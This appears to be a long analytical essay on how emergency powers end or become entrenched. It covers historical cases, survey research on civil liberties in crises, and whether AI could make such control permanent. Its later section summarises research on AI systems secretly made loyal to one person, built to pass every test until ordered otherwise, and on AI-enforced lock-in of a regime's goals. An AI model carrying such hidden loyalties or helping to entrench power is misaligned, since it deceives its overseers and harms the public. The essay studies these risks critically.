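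Almost every institution complied with Indira Gandhi's government during India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977. The police and the army obeyed throughout. Parliament, with many opposition members in prison, amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the emergency or her election, and it twice postponed the general election. Several regional high courts ruled that detainees could still ask a judge to examine whether their detention was lawful, but the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one in April 1976. The government later passed over the dissenter, Hans Raj Khanna, who was next in line to be chief justice.

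Indira Gandhi ended India's emergency herself, apparently through a miscalculation. In January 1977 she called an election for March and began releasing jailed opponents. Historians disagree about her reasons, but she probably expected to win, and she was unlikely to hear otherwise from a censored press or frightened officials. Her party lost heavily, and she lost her own seat. The government lifted the emergency within days, and she left office.

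India's next parliament made emergency rule harder to impose. From 1978 a government could declare an emergency only over war, external aggression or armed rebellion, and no longer over an internal disturbance. The cabinet had to advise it in writing, both houses had to approve it by a two-thirds majority within a month, and nobody could suspend the right to life and personal liberty. Emergency rule in India therefore led to tighter limits on emergency powers than before. This depended on Indira Gandhi holding a reasonably free election when she did not have to, and then accepting the result.

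### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that had rejected his budget and wanted to investigate his wife. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024 he went on television, accused his opponents of working with North Korean communists, and declared martial law. An order banned political activity and restricted the press. Soldiers went to the National Assembly and to the offices of the election commission.

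South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demands it, so at least 151 of them had to get into the building to vote. They pushed past soldiers and police, and some climbed the fence. At 01:02, about two and a half hours after President Yoon's broadcast declaring martial law, 190 members, including some from his own party, voted unanimously to end it. His cabinet lifted it at 04:30.

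According to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025), Yoon had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, but the soldiers did not stop the vote. The Israel Democracy Institute credits this to crowds of protesters, the parliament's staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Three months earlier, Kim Yong-hyun, who later helped Yoon plan martial law, had dismissed talk of it at his confirmation hearing as defence minister by asking whether the military would even follow such an order.

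The cabinet was much less of an obstacle. Yoon called eleven members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several testified that he had told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Supreme Court took a similar view in November 2026, when it overturned part of the case against former prime minister Han Duck-soo for proposing the meeting. *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* (Korea JoongAng Daily) summarises the majority's reasoning that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon, because he went ahead as soon as enough ministers were present.

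His own party's support was also unreliable. Its leaders at first repudiated the use of troops, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, but on 7 December most of its members boycotted the first impeachment vote, which failed because too few members took part. A second attempt passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, four months after parliament had stopped him within hours. If the soldiers had carried out their orders on the night he declared martial law, the court might never have heard the case. Yoon has since received a life sentence for insurrection, and News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that an appeals court will rule on it on 26 January 2027.

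### Wartime powers in Britain and the United States

Britain gave its government almost unlimited powers in the Second World War and took most of them back afterwards. Under Regulation 18B, the home secretary could detain people without trial if he believed they had hostile associations. He used it against more than 1,800 people, most of them in 1940, and released most of them before the war ended. In 1941 Britain's highest court ruled by four to one that judges could not ask whether his belief was reasonable. The government revoked the regulation in May 1945. Parliament had postponed the general election every year since 1940, with the agreement of the main parties. Britain held one within three months of Germany's surrender, and the prime minister, Winston Churchill, was voted out of office.

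Some of Britain's wartime controls remained for years after the war. Food rationing ended only in 1954, because food was still scarce. Identity cards were harder to justify. The government introduced them in 1939 to help with conscription and rationing, but by 1950 dozens of public bodies were using the register and police routinely asked to see the cards. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost in court, but the lord chief justice criticised the police for using a wartime law for purposes Parliament had never intended. A new government abolished the cards in 1952, nearly seven years after the war. Israel's state of emergency has lasted much longer. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how the Israeli parliament has regularly renewed it since 1948, partly because other rules would lapse without it. Israel has nonetheless continued to hold competitive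 elections.

In the United States, one surveillance power outlasted the Second World War because almost nobody knew about it. During the war, government censors read international telegrams. President Harry Truman ended censorship in August 1945, but that same month the army asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The companies feared they were breaking the law, and the defence secretary later reassured them. The NSA took over the programme and at its height picked out about 150,000 messages a month for its analysts. The programme ended only in May 1975, when Senate investigators were asking about it, and was one of those that led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act three years later.

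The worst wartime measure lasted about four years, but the harm it did took generations to repair. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from areas along the West Coast. Under it, the army sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to camps, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. The Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts that helped find them, and a wartime law had suspended the confidentiality of the bureau's records. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal by six to three, but ruled on the same day that the government could not keep holding citizens it admitted were loyal. The last of the main camps closed in March 1946.

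In 1948 Congress agreed to pay for lost property, but it paid only about a quarter of what people claimed. President Gerald Ford formally cancelled Roosevelt's order in 1976. A commission appointed by Congress then blamed the camps on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In 1988 Congress apologised and promised $20,000 to each survivor, and payments began in 1990, 48 years after the removals. In 2018 the Supreme Court said that its 1944 decision upholding the removals had been wrong. American elections were free throughout those decades but did little for a small and unpopular minority, so the survival of democracy is a low standard for judging whether emergency powers were safe.

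### The pandemic

Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 let Parliament vote on its temporary powers every six months, and most of the act was set to expire after two years. It also let officials detain people who might be infectious, and prosecutors who reviewed the charges police brought under this power in the first year found every one of them wrong. Most of the act expired on schedule in March 2022. But ministers had made most of the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act, which has no expiry date and can be used again in the next epidemic. They often published the rules first and asked Parliament to approve them weeks later. The lockdowns ended mainly because vaccines worked and voters and many government MPs were tired of them.

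It was also unclear when a pandemic stopped being an emergency. The O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, argued that once scientists could predict further outbreaks, governments should use narrower measures, as they do for influenza. On this view, an emergency can end while the virus is still spreading. The same argument could apply after an AI disaster if dangerous models remained in circulation but authorities had learned to deal with them.

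China's health codes gave officials far more direct control. From February 2020, phone apps assigned each person a green, yellow or red code based on travel, contacts and test results, and people without a green code could not board a train or enter many buildings. The rules behind the colours varied between cities and were mostly secret. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. Their codes turned red, though they had no known connection to an outbreak. After an outcry, the authorities admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

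Local officials had turned a health measure into a way of stopping a protest by changing entries in a database. But protests spread across Chinese cities that November, and in December the government abandoned its Covid controls. It switched off the national travel-tracking app, and local governments gradually stopped using the health codes. This may have been a smaller concession than it looks, since the police still had cameras, phone records and identity checks on trains.

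Singapore's Covid contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones had been nearby, and kept the records on the phone for 25 days. If someone tested positive, health officials could collect the records and match them to phone numbers. In June 2020 the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined, another minister told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal code and had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of that law when he gave his assurance.

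Within a month parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. The government later shut the system down and deleted its data, except for the records connected with the murder case. The episode hardly made Singapore more authoritarian, but it shows that a sincere promise about a new database can offer no protection if an older law already gives police access.

### How Apple and Google limited what governments could collect

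Apple and Google designed a system that would have made the Singapore police's request almost pointless. In May 2020 they released software that let health authorities build contact-tracing apps without learning who had met whom. It worked as follows:

1. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to produce short codes that changed every ten to twenty minutes.
2. The phone broadcast these codes by Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from phones nearby.
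3. A user who tested positive could choose to upload her own recent daily keys to a public server.
4. Every other phone downloaded those keys, worked out the codes they would have produced, and checked them against the codes it had stored.
5. If enough of them matched, the phone warned its owner.

The server held only random keys from people who had tested positive. The list of encounters stayed on each person's phone, so a health ministry could not give the police a map of the population's contacts, even under a court order. The companies also allowed only public health authorities to use the system and banned the apps from collecting location data.

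Several governments wanted centralised contact-tracing apps instead of Apple and Google's design. France asked Apple to relax a restriction on how other apps used Bluetooth in the background on iPhones. Apple refused, and France launched a centralised app that few people used. Germany switched to the companies' design in April 2020. Britain tested its own centralised app on the Isle of Wight, found that it detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones, and abandoned it in June. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the replacement app because it would have asked infected users to upload a list of the places they had visited.

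The apps were still useful despite the restrictions. Researchers later estimated that the app in England and Wales prevented several hundred thousand infections by the end of 2020. But health officials lost information about where people were catching the virus, and that information might have saved lives. Two American companies had also overruled elected governments on a question of public health. Most people who care about privacy welcomed the result, but nobody had voted for it, and the companies could have chosen different terms. After an AI disaster, the developers of frontier models could have similar power. They could refuse a government's demand for surveillance or build the surveillance themselves.

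### What separated the outcomes

| Case | Parliament | Courts | Security forces | What ended emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Gave the cabinet power to make laws | No effective challenge | Obeyed | Defeat in war, after 12 years |
| Turkey, 2016 | Leader's party had a majority | Would not review decrees | Loyal forces defeated the rebels | Lapsed after 2 years, with new powers for the president |
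| El Salvador, 2022 | Leader's party had two-thirds | Leader's party had replaced the top judges | Obeyed | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| Hungary, 2020 | Leader's party had two-thirds | Avoided ruling on decrees in 2025 | No order comparable to Yoon's | Election defeat, after 6 years |
| India, 1975 | Leader's party had a majority | Supreme Court gave way | Obeyed | Election defeat, after 21 months |
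| South Korea, 2024 | Opposition had a majority | Removed the president | Hesitated | Parliament's vote, within about 6 hours |

Control of parliament best explains the outcomes in these six cases. South Korea is the only one where the leader lacked a majority, and the only one where anyone stopped the emergency at the start. Courts mattered mainly when parliament already opposed the leader. Where one party controlled parliament, judges tended to give way, or the ruling party had already chosen them. Courts are therefore a weak defence on their own, although six cases are too few to separate their effect from parliament's.

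A leader's intentions are a poor guide to how an emergency ends. Yoon had talked about martial law for months and had moved a defence minister who opposed it to another post, so he was at least as determined as Gandhi, who acted within two weeks of losing a court case. Intentions matter more for judging how much the emergency itself changed. Hitler, Erdoğan and Bukele were all weakening their opponents before their crises began, and might have entrenched themselves without those crises, but more slowly. The same problem makes the cross-country averages hard to interpret.

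The outcome in South Korea ultimately depended on soldiers, which is why the claim that AI could replace reluctant soldiers and officials is so important. Gandhi in India and Orbán in Hungary each held an election while the emergency was in force, lost, and left office without the security forces having to refuse orders. A ruler with better information about public opinion might not have risked an election.

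South Korea may also be an unusually encouraging case, because there had been no disaster and people could see no need for soldiers. Germany had had a fire, Turkey a coup attempt and El Salvador a massacre, and legislators who refused emergency powers would have had to explain themselves to frightened voters. An AI attack that killed thousands of people would put lawmakers in a position much closer to that of legislators in those three countries.

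Centralised data had little to do with most of these outcomes. Hitler and Indira Gandhi managed with paper files and arrest lists. Data mattered more to what a few officials could do to particular people, as the red codes in Zhengzhou showed. There is no sign that any of the pandemic systems kept a government in power that would otherwise have fallen, but the clearest political abuse came in China, where the ruling party faces no contested national elections.

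## Surveys and experiments on what the public accepts in a crisis

Whether legislators refuse emergency powers after a disaster depends partly on how much frightened voters would accept. Fear seems to make people more willing to give up civil liberties, though they give up some far more readily than others. The best evidence comes from surveys after terrorist attacks and during the pandemic.

### Americans after September 2001

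Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analysed a telephone survey of nearly 1,500 Americans that ran from November 2001 to January 2002. Most of the nine questions offered a choice between a security measure and a civil liberty. Davis and Silver scored people by how often they chose liberty.

Support depended heavily on the measure. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 92 per cent opposed investigating non-violent protesters and 66 per cent opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and emails. But 54 per cent supported a national identity card, and 71 per cent wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation. The university's headline is more reassuring than the journal article on the same survey, which concluded that a large threat can bring about "a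 substantial willingness to give up rights". Both are fair readings, since most people defended most liberties but worried people defended fewer.

People who worried about the country were more willing to trade liberties for security, but fear for one's own safety had no such connection, as Bruce Russett notes in his review of Davis's later book for the Independent Institute. Davis and Silver also found that people with little trust in government were less willing to make the trade, however threatened they felt. They estimated that someone who was not worried about another attack and never trusted the federal government would choose liberty about 70 per cent of the time, compared with slightly less than half the time for someone who was very worried and always trusted it.

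Davis and Silver also reported that worry reduced support for liberties most among people who trusted the government. In Davis's later regression on the same survey, this interaction between worry and trust was not statistically significant. The evidence that each matters separately is stronger.

Liberals were less willing than conservatives to give up liberties, but they moved towards the conservative position when they felt the threat was high. A president could therefore find the opposition's voters easiest to persuade just when he asks for new powers. African Americans were much less willing to give up liberties than white or Latino Americans, which Davis and Silver thought might reflect the group's long struggle for rights.

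A single survey cannot show that fear caused any of these answers, because people who care little about civil liberties may worry more about terrorists.

### Fear and rights during the pandemic

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues had a much better chance of finding the cause in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), with about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. They surveyed roughly 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. In March and April 2020, they also ran a longer survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea.

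People rated their agreement with statements about giving up rights from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a score above 5 as willing. In the weekly survey, about three-quarters of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights in a crisis like Covid, and 57 per cent were willing to suspend democratic procedures and give their leader more power. Early in the pandemic, 61 per cent of Americans were willing to sacrifice their own rights, compared with more than 80 per cent of Chinese respondents. The Chinese figure may be unreliable because people may not have felt free to answer honestly. The researchers left several questions about democracy out of the Chinese survey because they were too sensitive.

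Alsan and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model:

Person i gives up liberty j if Rᵢ > cᵢⱼ

Rᵢ is the risk that person i perceives, and cᵢⱼ is the level of risk at which she would give up liberty j. A disaster can increase consent by raising Rᵢ or by lowering cᵢⱼ. If it only raises Rᵢ, consent should fall as the fear passes. If it lowers cᵢⱼ, people will accept restrictions more easily in the next crisis, as Higgs's theory predicts. The researchers did not try to separate the two effects.

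The researchers tested in two ways whether fear increased consent. First, they used weekly changes in Covid deaths within each region, adjusting for general trends and government policies. Second, they ran an experiment in the longer survey, showing a random half of respondents outside China material on how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They used both to estimate how consent would change if worry about health rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ.

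| Willing to give up | Increase estimated from local deaths (percentage points) | Increase estimated from the experiment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own rights in general | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Privacy protections | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| A free press | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 |

The experiment itself produced much smaller effects than these. The material raised worry by only 0.13 of a standard deviation, so it increased willingness to give up one's own rights by about 2 percentage points (0.13 × 16). The 16-point estimate assumes that a much greater fear would have a proportionately greater effect, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 31 points. A deadly AI attack would frighten people far more than a few screens of information, but nobody knows whether their willingness to give up rights would rise in proportion.

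The poorest quarter of people were 14 percentage points less willing to give up their rights than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled North Korea, or whose close relatives had, were also unusually reluctant. Supporters of the party in power were only 4 points more willing than others.

Majority support for a measure may therefore be poor evidence of whether the people it would hurt most accept it. According to a 2015 analysis in Civil Beat, Americans' support for surveillance depends largely on who is under suspicion. The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 is an extreme example of what a majority may tolerate when it expects the harm to fall on others.

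### What frightened people refuse

Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis*, distinguished policies that intrude on daily life from those that attack fundamental political rights. They ran experiments in the United States and Britain during the pandemic. In some experiments, people judged packages of policies whose features varied at random, and in others they read short scenarios that differed in a few details.

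In *Is COVID-19 a Threat to Liberal Democracy?*, De Vries, one of the researchers, summarised an earlier version of the work. De Vries reported that people's attitudes to civil liberties were malleable, but that people fairly firmly resisted censoring the press, banning protest, denying due process to accused people and postponing elections indefinitely, even when party leaders pushed for these policies.

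This seems to conflict with the 57 per cent who told Alsan and colleagues that they would suspend democratic procedures. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The survey asked about suspending procedures "in order to ensure swift government actions", which gives a good reason for the suspension but doesn't specify what people would give up. Few people who agreed would have pictured a cancelled election. The same thing happened with privacy in their longer survey. About 58 per cent were willing to relax privacy protections, but when the researchers asked how many of every 100 Covid deaths the government would have to prevent to justify tracking everyone's phones, the average answer was 55.

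After an AI disaster, a government would probably meet more resistance if it openly postponed an election than if it began monitoring network traffic. Surveillance is therefore the easier first step for a leader who wants to entrench himself, and he could later use it against people who object to his next step.

It is less clear whether distrust of the government would make people resist emergency measures. The Loop's *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that fearful people who strongly distrusted their government were as likely to accept phone surveillance and army-controlled curfews as those who trusted it most. Davis and Silver had found that distrust made people less willing to give up civil liberties even when they felt threatened by terrorism. One possible reason for the difference is that people could see the effects of Covid for themselves but mostly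 had to rely on officials to know whether terrorists were planning another attack. After an AI attack, people might also have to rely on officials to know whether another was coming.

Reminding people of a danger does not always change their views. In August 2021, when Covid cases were low, researchers tried to remind people of their fears of the virus and found that this did not decrease support for liberal democracy (*COVID-19-related anxieties do not decrease support for liberal democracy*). People had by then lived with the virus for well over a year, so a reminder may have added little to what they already felt.

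Warnings about government abuse can also reduce people's willingness to give up rights. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. A randomly chosen group read about infringements of civil liberties in China and South Korea. They became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long term, but their support for democratic procedures in general did not increase.

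### How long consent lasts

Alsan and colleagues found that people's willingness to give up rights during the COVID-19 pandemic fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and the middle of June 2020, as cases and worry declined. They had no survey answers from before the pandemic, so they could not tell whether attitudes had returned to their earlier level.

Polls after the Oklahoma City bombing suggest an even faster change. In April 1995, the month of the attack, 53 per cent of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By March 1996 the figure was 32 per cent, and it was the same a year later. The polls came from different organisations but used almost identical wording.

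Davis and Silver, in *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, interviewed some of their 2001 participants again in 2003 and 2004. Most were still worried about another attack, but they had become more protective of some liberties. Opposition to indefinite detention rose from 51 to 61 per cent, and support for teachers' right to criticise government policy rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Opposition to electronic surveillance hardly changed, at 65 per cent in the first survey and 67 per cent in the last. Only 349 of the original participants took part in the last survey, so small changes mean little.

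Trust in the authorities changed more. According to Russett's review for the Independent Institute, more than 60 per cent of Americans trusted them just after the attacks, but only about 30 per cent did by late 2004. Between the second and third surveys, people whose trust fell tended to become more protective of liberties, while changes in worry about terrorism made no clear difference. So consent declined mainly because people lost trust in the government, much less because they thought the danger had passed. A government that handled an AI disaster well and stayed popular might keep the public's consent much longer, as Bukele has in El Salvador.

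People can also become more protective of liberties in general without turning against a particular law. In 2003, 62 per cent of those surveyed thought the Patriot Act would make them safer, as did 58 per cent in 2004. According to the Civil Beat analysis, a slight majority of Americans probably supported renewing surveillance provisions in 2015, but the polling was too inconsistent for firm conclusions.

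### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have presented people with a scenario of a deadly AI accident or attack and then measured how much surveillance, state control of AI or emergency rule they would accept. Polls in 2026 found majorities in favour of stricter rules for AI, but supporting such rules is different from accepting emergency measures. Someone who wants companies to test their models before release may strongly object to the government monitoring her messages. She may even want the rules because they would make a disaster, and the emergency powers that follow it, less likely.

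A good experiment would randomly assign people to read about the same blackout, with the same number of deaths, caused by an AI system, human hackers or a storm. A control group would read about no disaster. Comparing the AI group with the hacker group would show whether AI itself changes what people accept. Researchers could also vary the number of deaths and the president's party. They would then ask about specific powers, such as monitoring all network traffic, shutting down a frontier model or postponing an election. Each question should state who would hold the power, for how long, and whether a court could stop its use.

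A second stage could test for a ratchet in public opinion. Six months later, the same people would read that the danger had passed. Half would read that the monitoring was still running and decide whether to end it. The other half would decide whether to introduce the same monitoring for the first time. If many more people would keep it than introduce it, then having a power in place increases support for it even after its original purpose has gone.

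The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between them. For a difference of 2 points, roughly what Alsan and colleagues' material produced, it would need nearly 10,000 in each. Reading about a blackout is also very different from living through one, a problem researchers could partly address by running the survey now, in a calm period, and repeating it within days of a serious incident.

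### Consent and what governments do

Even a perfect experiment would be weak evidence of what a government would do, partly because opinions about security are easy to change. In Davis and Silver's first survey, interviewers gave people an argument against their own answers. Among people who supported the indefinite detention of foreign suspects, about two in five became more protective of liberty when told that innocent people could be locked up for a long time without charge. About two in five opponents moved the other way when told that detention might prevent crimes. After a real disaster, the president would repeatedly make the argument for security on television, and public opinion would depend partly on whether anyone was making the argument for liberty.

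Stated opinions have some connection with behaviour. Alsan and colleagues let a separate group direct $1,000 of the researchers' money to civil liberties organisations and promote petitions against Covid restrictions. People's choices closely matched their survey answers. But giving away someone else's money is much easier than voting against a popular government because of a surveillance law, especially when the same vote decides taxes and health care.

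Leaders can also act without asking the public. The NSA secretly began monitoring calls and emails in the same months that two-thirds of Americans told Davis and Silver's interviewers they opposed it. The South Koreans who gathered at parliament in December 2024 could reject martial law only because President Yoon had announced it on television.

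## Whether AI could make emergency control permanent

Dictators usually lose power to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers overthrew 205 of them. Popular uprisings drove out 32, 30 gave way to pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

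The fall of a dictator often changes little, because his successor may keep the same police and laws. Lock-in depends on whether the system survives, whoever runs it. Totalitarian regimes demand complete obedience from everyone they rule. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of such regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home and trouble over the succession. Economic failure can contribute to all of these, since a government short of money struggles to pay soldiers or feed cities. Rulers who wanted their system to last forever would have to overcome all these dangers, and some writers think advanced AI could enable them to do so.

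### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

Even the harshest ruler depends on thousands of people to carry out his orders, and they can hesitate, as soldiers did in Seoul in December 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. It considers a period in which AI systems do most scientific research and make a century of progress in less than ten years. A ruler could then build police and military forces of drones and robots that follow his orders without question, and use other AI systems to run the ministries.

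*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways such systems could help someone seize power in the first place. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Someone with access to a system's training could make it secretly loyal to one person, so that it passed every test and served the state normally until that person told it to do otherwise. Or a handful of people in a company or government could keep the best systems to themselves, giving them the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and hackers that nobody else could match.

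An AI disaster could make exclusive access to the most capable AI models more likely. A government that had just suffered an attack would have good reason to restrict them to a few approved users. These might include the president's office and the army but not the courts or the opposition. But the head of an AI company could hoard a powerful model without a disaster, by delaying its release.

A coup also needs people to guard the television station and make arrests, so a ruler will need soldiers until robots can do that work. Officers who could see that machines were about to replace them would have a reason to act against him while they still could, so the years of transition might be unusually dangerous for him. An emergency would help him through those years, because he could present each new machine as a defence against the next attack.

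Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no coup in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, much as some states fund themselves with oil, and a general strike would hardly matter. People might willingly hand these functions over to AI systems, one at a time, because the systems did them better.

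Gradual disempowerment could weaken rulers too. A minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends because he cannot follow its reasoning has little power of his own. The process could therefore make the future permanently worse without keeping anyone who held emergency powers in charge.

### The succession

Caplan (2008) argued in *The totalitarian threat* that succession is a central reason totalitarian rule has not lasted. Stalin's successors in the Soviet Union and Mao's in China kept their parties in power but gave up much of the terror. In his summary of the chapter, *What the Future Holds*, Caplan argued that a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. But a totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were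 any technology that helps with succession and any movement towards world government, because a world government would have no freer neighbours.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could be such a technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. With it, a group that already dominated the world could try to preserve its rule as follows:

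1. The founders record their goals in detail, for example in an AI system that answers questions as they would want.
2. They store many copies of this system in different places.
3. The copies regularly check one another, and the majority corrects any copy that has changed.
4. When a situation arises that the founders did not foresee, the AI systems running the state consult an unchanged copy of the original.
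5. Those systems control enough weapons and industry to stop anyone from replacing them.

The third step is easier than it may sound. Suppose each of five copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of developing an error between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies develop errors between the same two checks, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. More copies and more frequent checks make the chance smaller. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

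MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with religions and political institutions that have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Human judges still interpret constitutions differently as times change. A government could avoid this by using AI judges and replacing them every year with fresh copies of the same system.

But copying protects only against errors that differ between copies. If the original misunderstood its founders, or had a security flaw, every copy would have the same fault. The scheme also works only if its builders can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If they tried and failed, the result could be a different catastrophe, in which AI systems rule though nobody wanted them to.

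A ruler might not want the scheme either. To bind his successors, he would have to give the machines power that no later human could take back, and he could hardly do that and keep an easy way to take it back himself. He would also disappoint children and deputies who expected to inherit real power and could cause him trouble while he still ruled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue convincingly that AI could make lock-in technically possible, but say much less about whether anyone would choose it.

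### Rivals abroad

A regime that had solved all its domestic problems could still lose a war. 80,000 Hours argues that most other countries would have a strong incentive to resist a totalitarian superpower. The usual counterargument is that one country might get so far ahead in AI that the others could not stop it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead of another on the same path stays ahead by the same proportion. But if AI makes growth itself accelerate, the size of the economy at time t might follow

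E(t) = exp(t²)

A country that is one unit of time ahead then has an economy exp((t + 1)² − t²) = exp(2t + 1) times as large as its rival's. The ratio is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2, although both countries follow the same path. The result depends entirely on growth continuing to accelerate. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that spies copy the leader's technology, or that rivals attack before the gap becomes too wide, a danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss elsewhere in the paper.

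*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that rivalry could also end if advanced technology made defence so much easier than attack that nobody could take territory from anybody else. Forethought thinks this could happen if people settled other star systems, and that whoever held a system first might then keep it indefinitely. On Earth, strong defences would make the world harder to conquer, but they would also make tyrants safer in their own countries. Rulers might also sign treaties to leave one another alone, which AI systems would enforce even if both sides came to regret them.

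Competition between states protects better against one permanent world regime than against several permanent national ones. It may even encourage permanent national regimes, since a foreign threat gives rulers a reason to keep emergency powers.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein thinks AI could concentrate power in the American presidency through five mechanisms. His hypothetical attack on critical infrastructure illustrates only one of them, and the other four could operate without an emergency.

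| Mechanism | How it would add to the president's power | Does it need a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | The president uses broad crisis powers, and courts defer | It needs an emergency, though perhaps a small one |
| Perfect enforcement | AI detects every breach of a law, so limited staff no longer force officials to be selective | No |
| Information dominance | The government floods the public with messages written for each person | No |
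| The national security "black box" | Secret AI systems act within minutes, before Congress can find out | No, a hostile probe of a network is enough |
| The unitary executive | AI checks officials' work against the president's wishes | No |

The last mechanism takes its name from a constitutional theory that the president should control every decision in the executive branch. In practice no president could, because the branch has nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control possible, and that it had already begun to in 2025. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency asked federal employees to describe their week's work, and used AI to assess whether that work was essential. Officials could use the same methods to look for signs of disloyalty. They could also train a model on the president's speeches and orders, and use it to check every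 memo against his probable views.

This mechanism is the most directly relevant to entrenchment, because officials who can stall or refuse help stop a president from misusing his other powers. Perfect enforcement is less clearly a threat, because a president who fined every speeding driver would soon be unpopular with his own voters. He would gain more from a system that recorded everyone's offences and let him choose whom to prosecute.

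A disaster could still matter. After an attack, Congress might pay for systems it had previously refused to fund, and agencies might merge databases that the law had kept apart. But if four of the five mechanisms can operate without a disaster, some of the entrenchment that follows a disaster would probably have happened anyway.

### Surveillance as protection

The case for keeping surveillance after an AI disaster is strongest if people can easily use AI to do enormous harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

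Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use one, a population of eight billion would include 800 attackers. Punishing them afterwards would not be enough, so governments would have to stop each one in advance.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes by small groups, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Devastation, which civilisation could survive, means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than ten years.

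For a danger like the homemade bomb, the remedy would be near-universal surveillance and a global authority to make sure every country carried it out. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to read this as a call for a global surveillance state, because Bostrom was exploring what would follow if such a dangerous technology existed.

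Caplan replies that the remedy could itself cause an existential catastrophe. In a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that "moderation and inaction are underrated" and warned that exaggerated fears of doom could lead to a world government and then to totalitarian rule. His examples are mainly countries that did great damage by waging "total war" on poverty. They are a reason not to rush to fight a problem that is bad but bearable, but they are much less persuasive if the danger really is a bomb that anyone can build.

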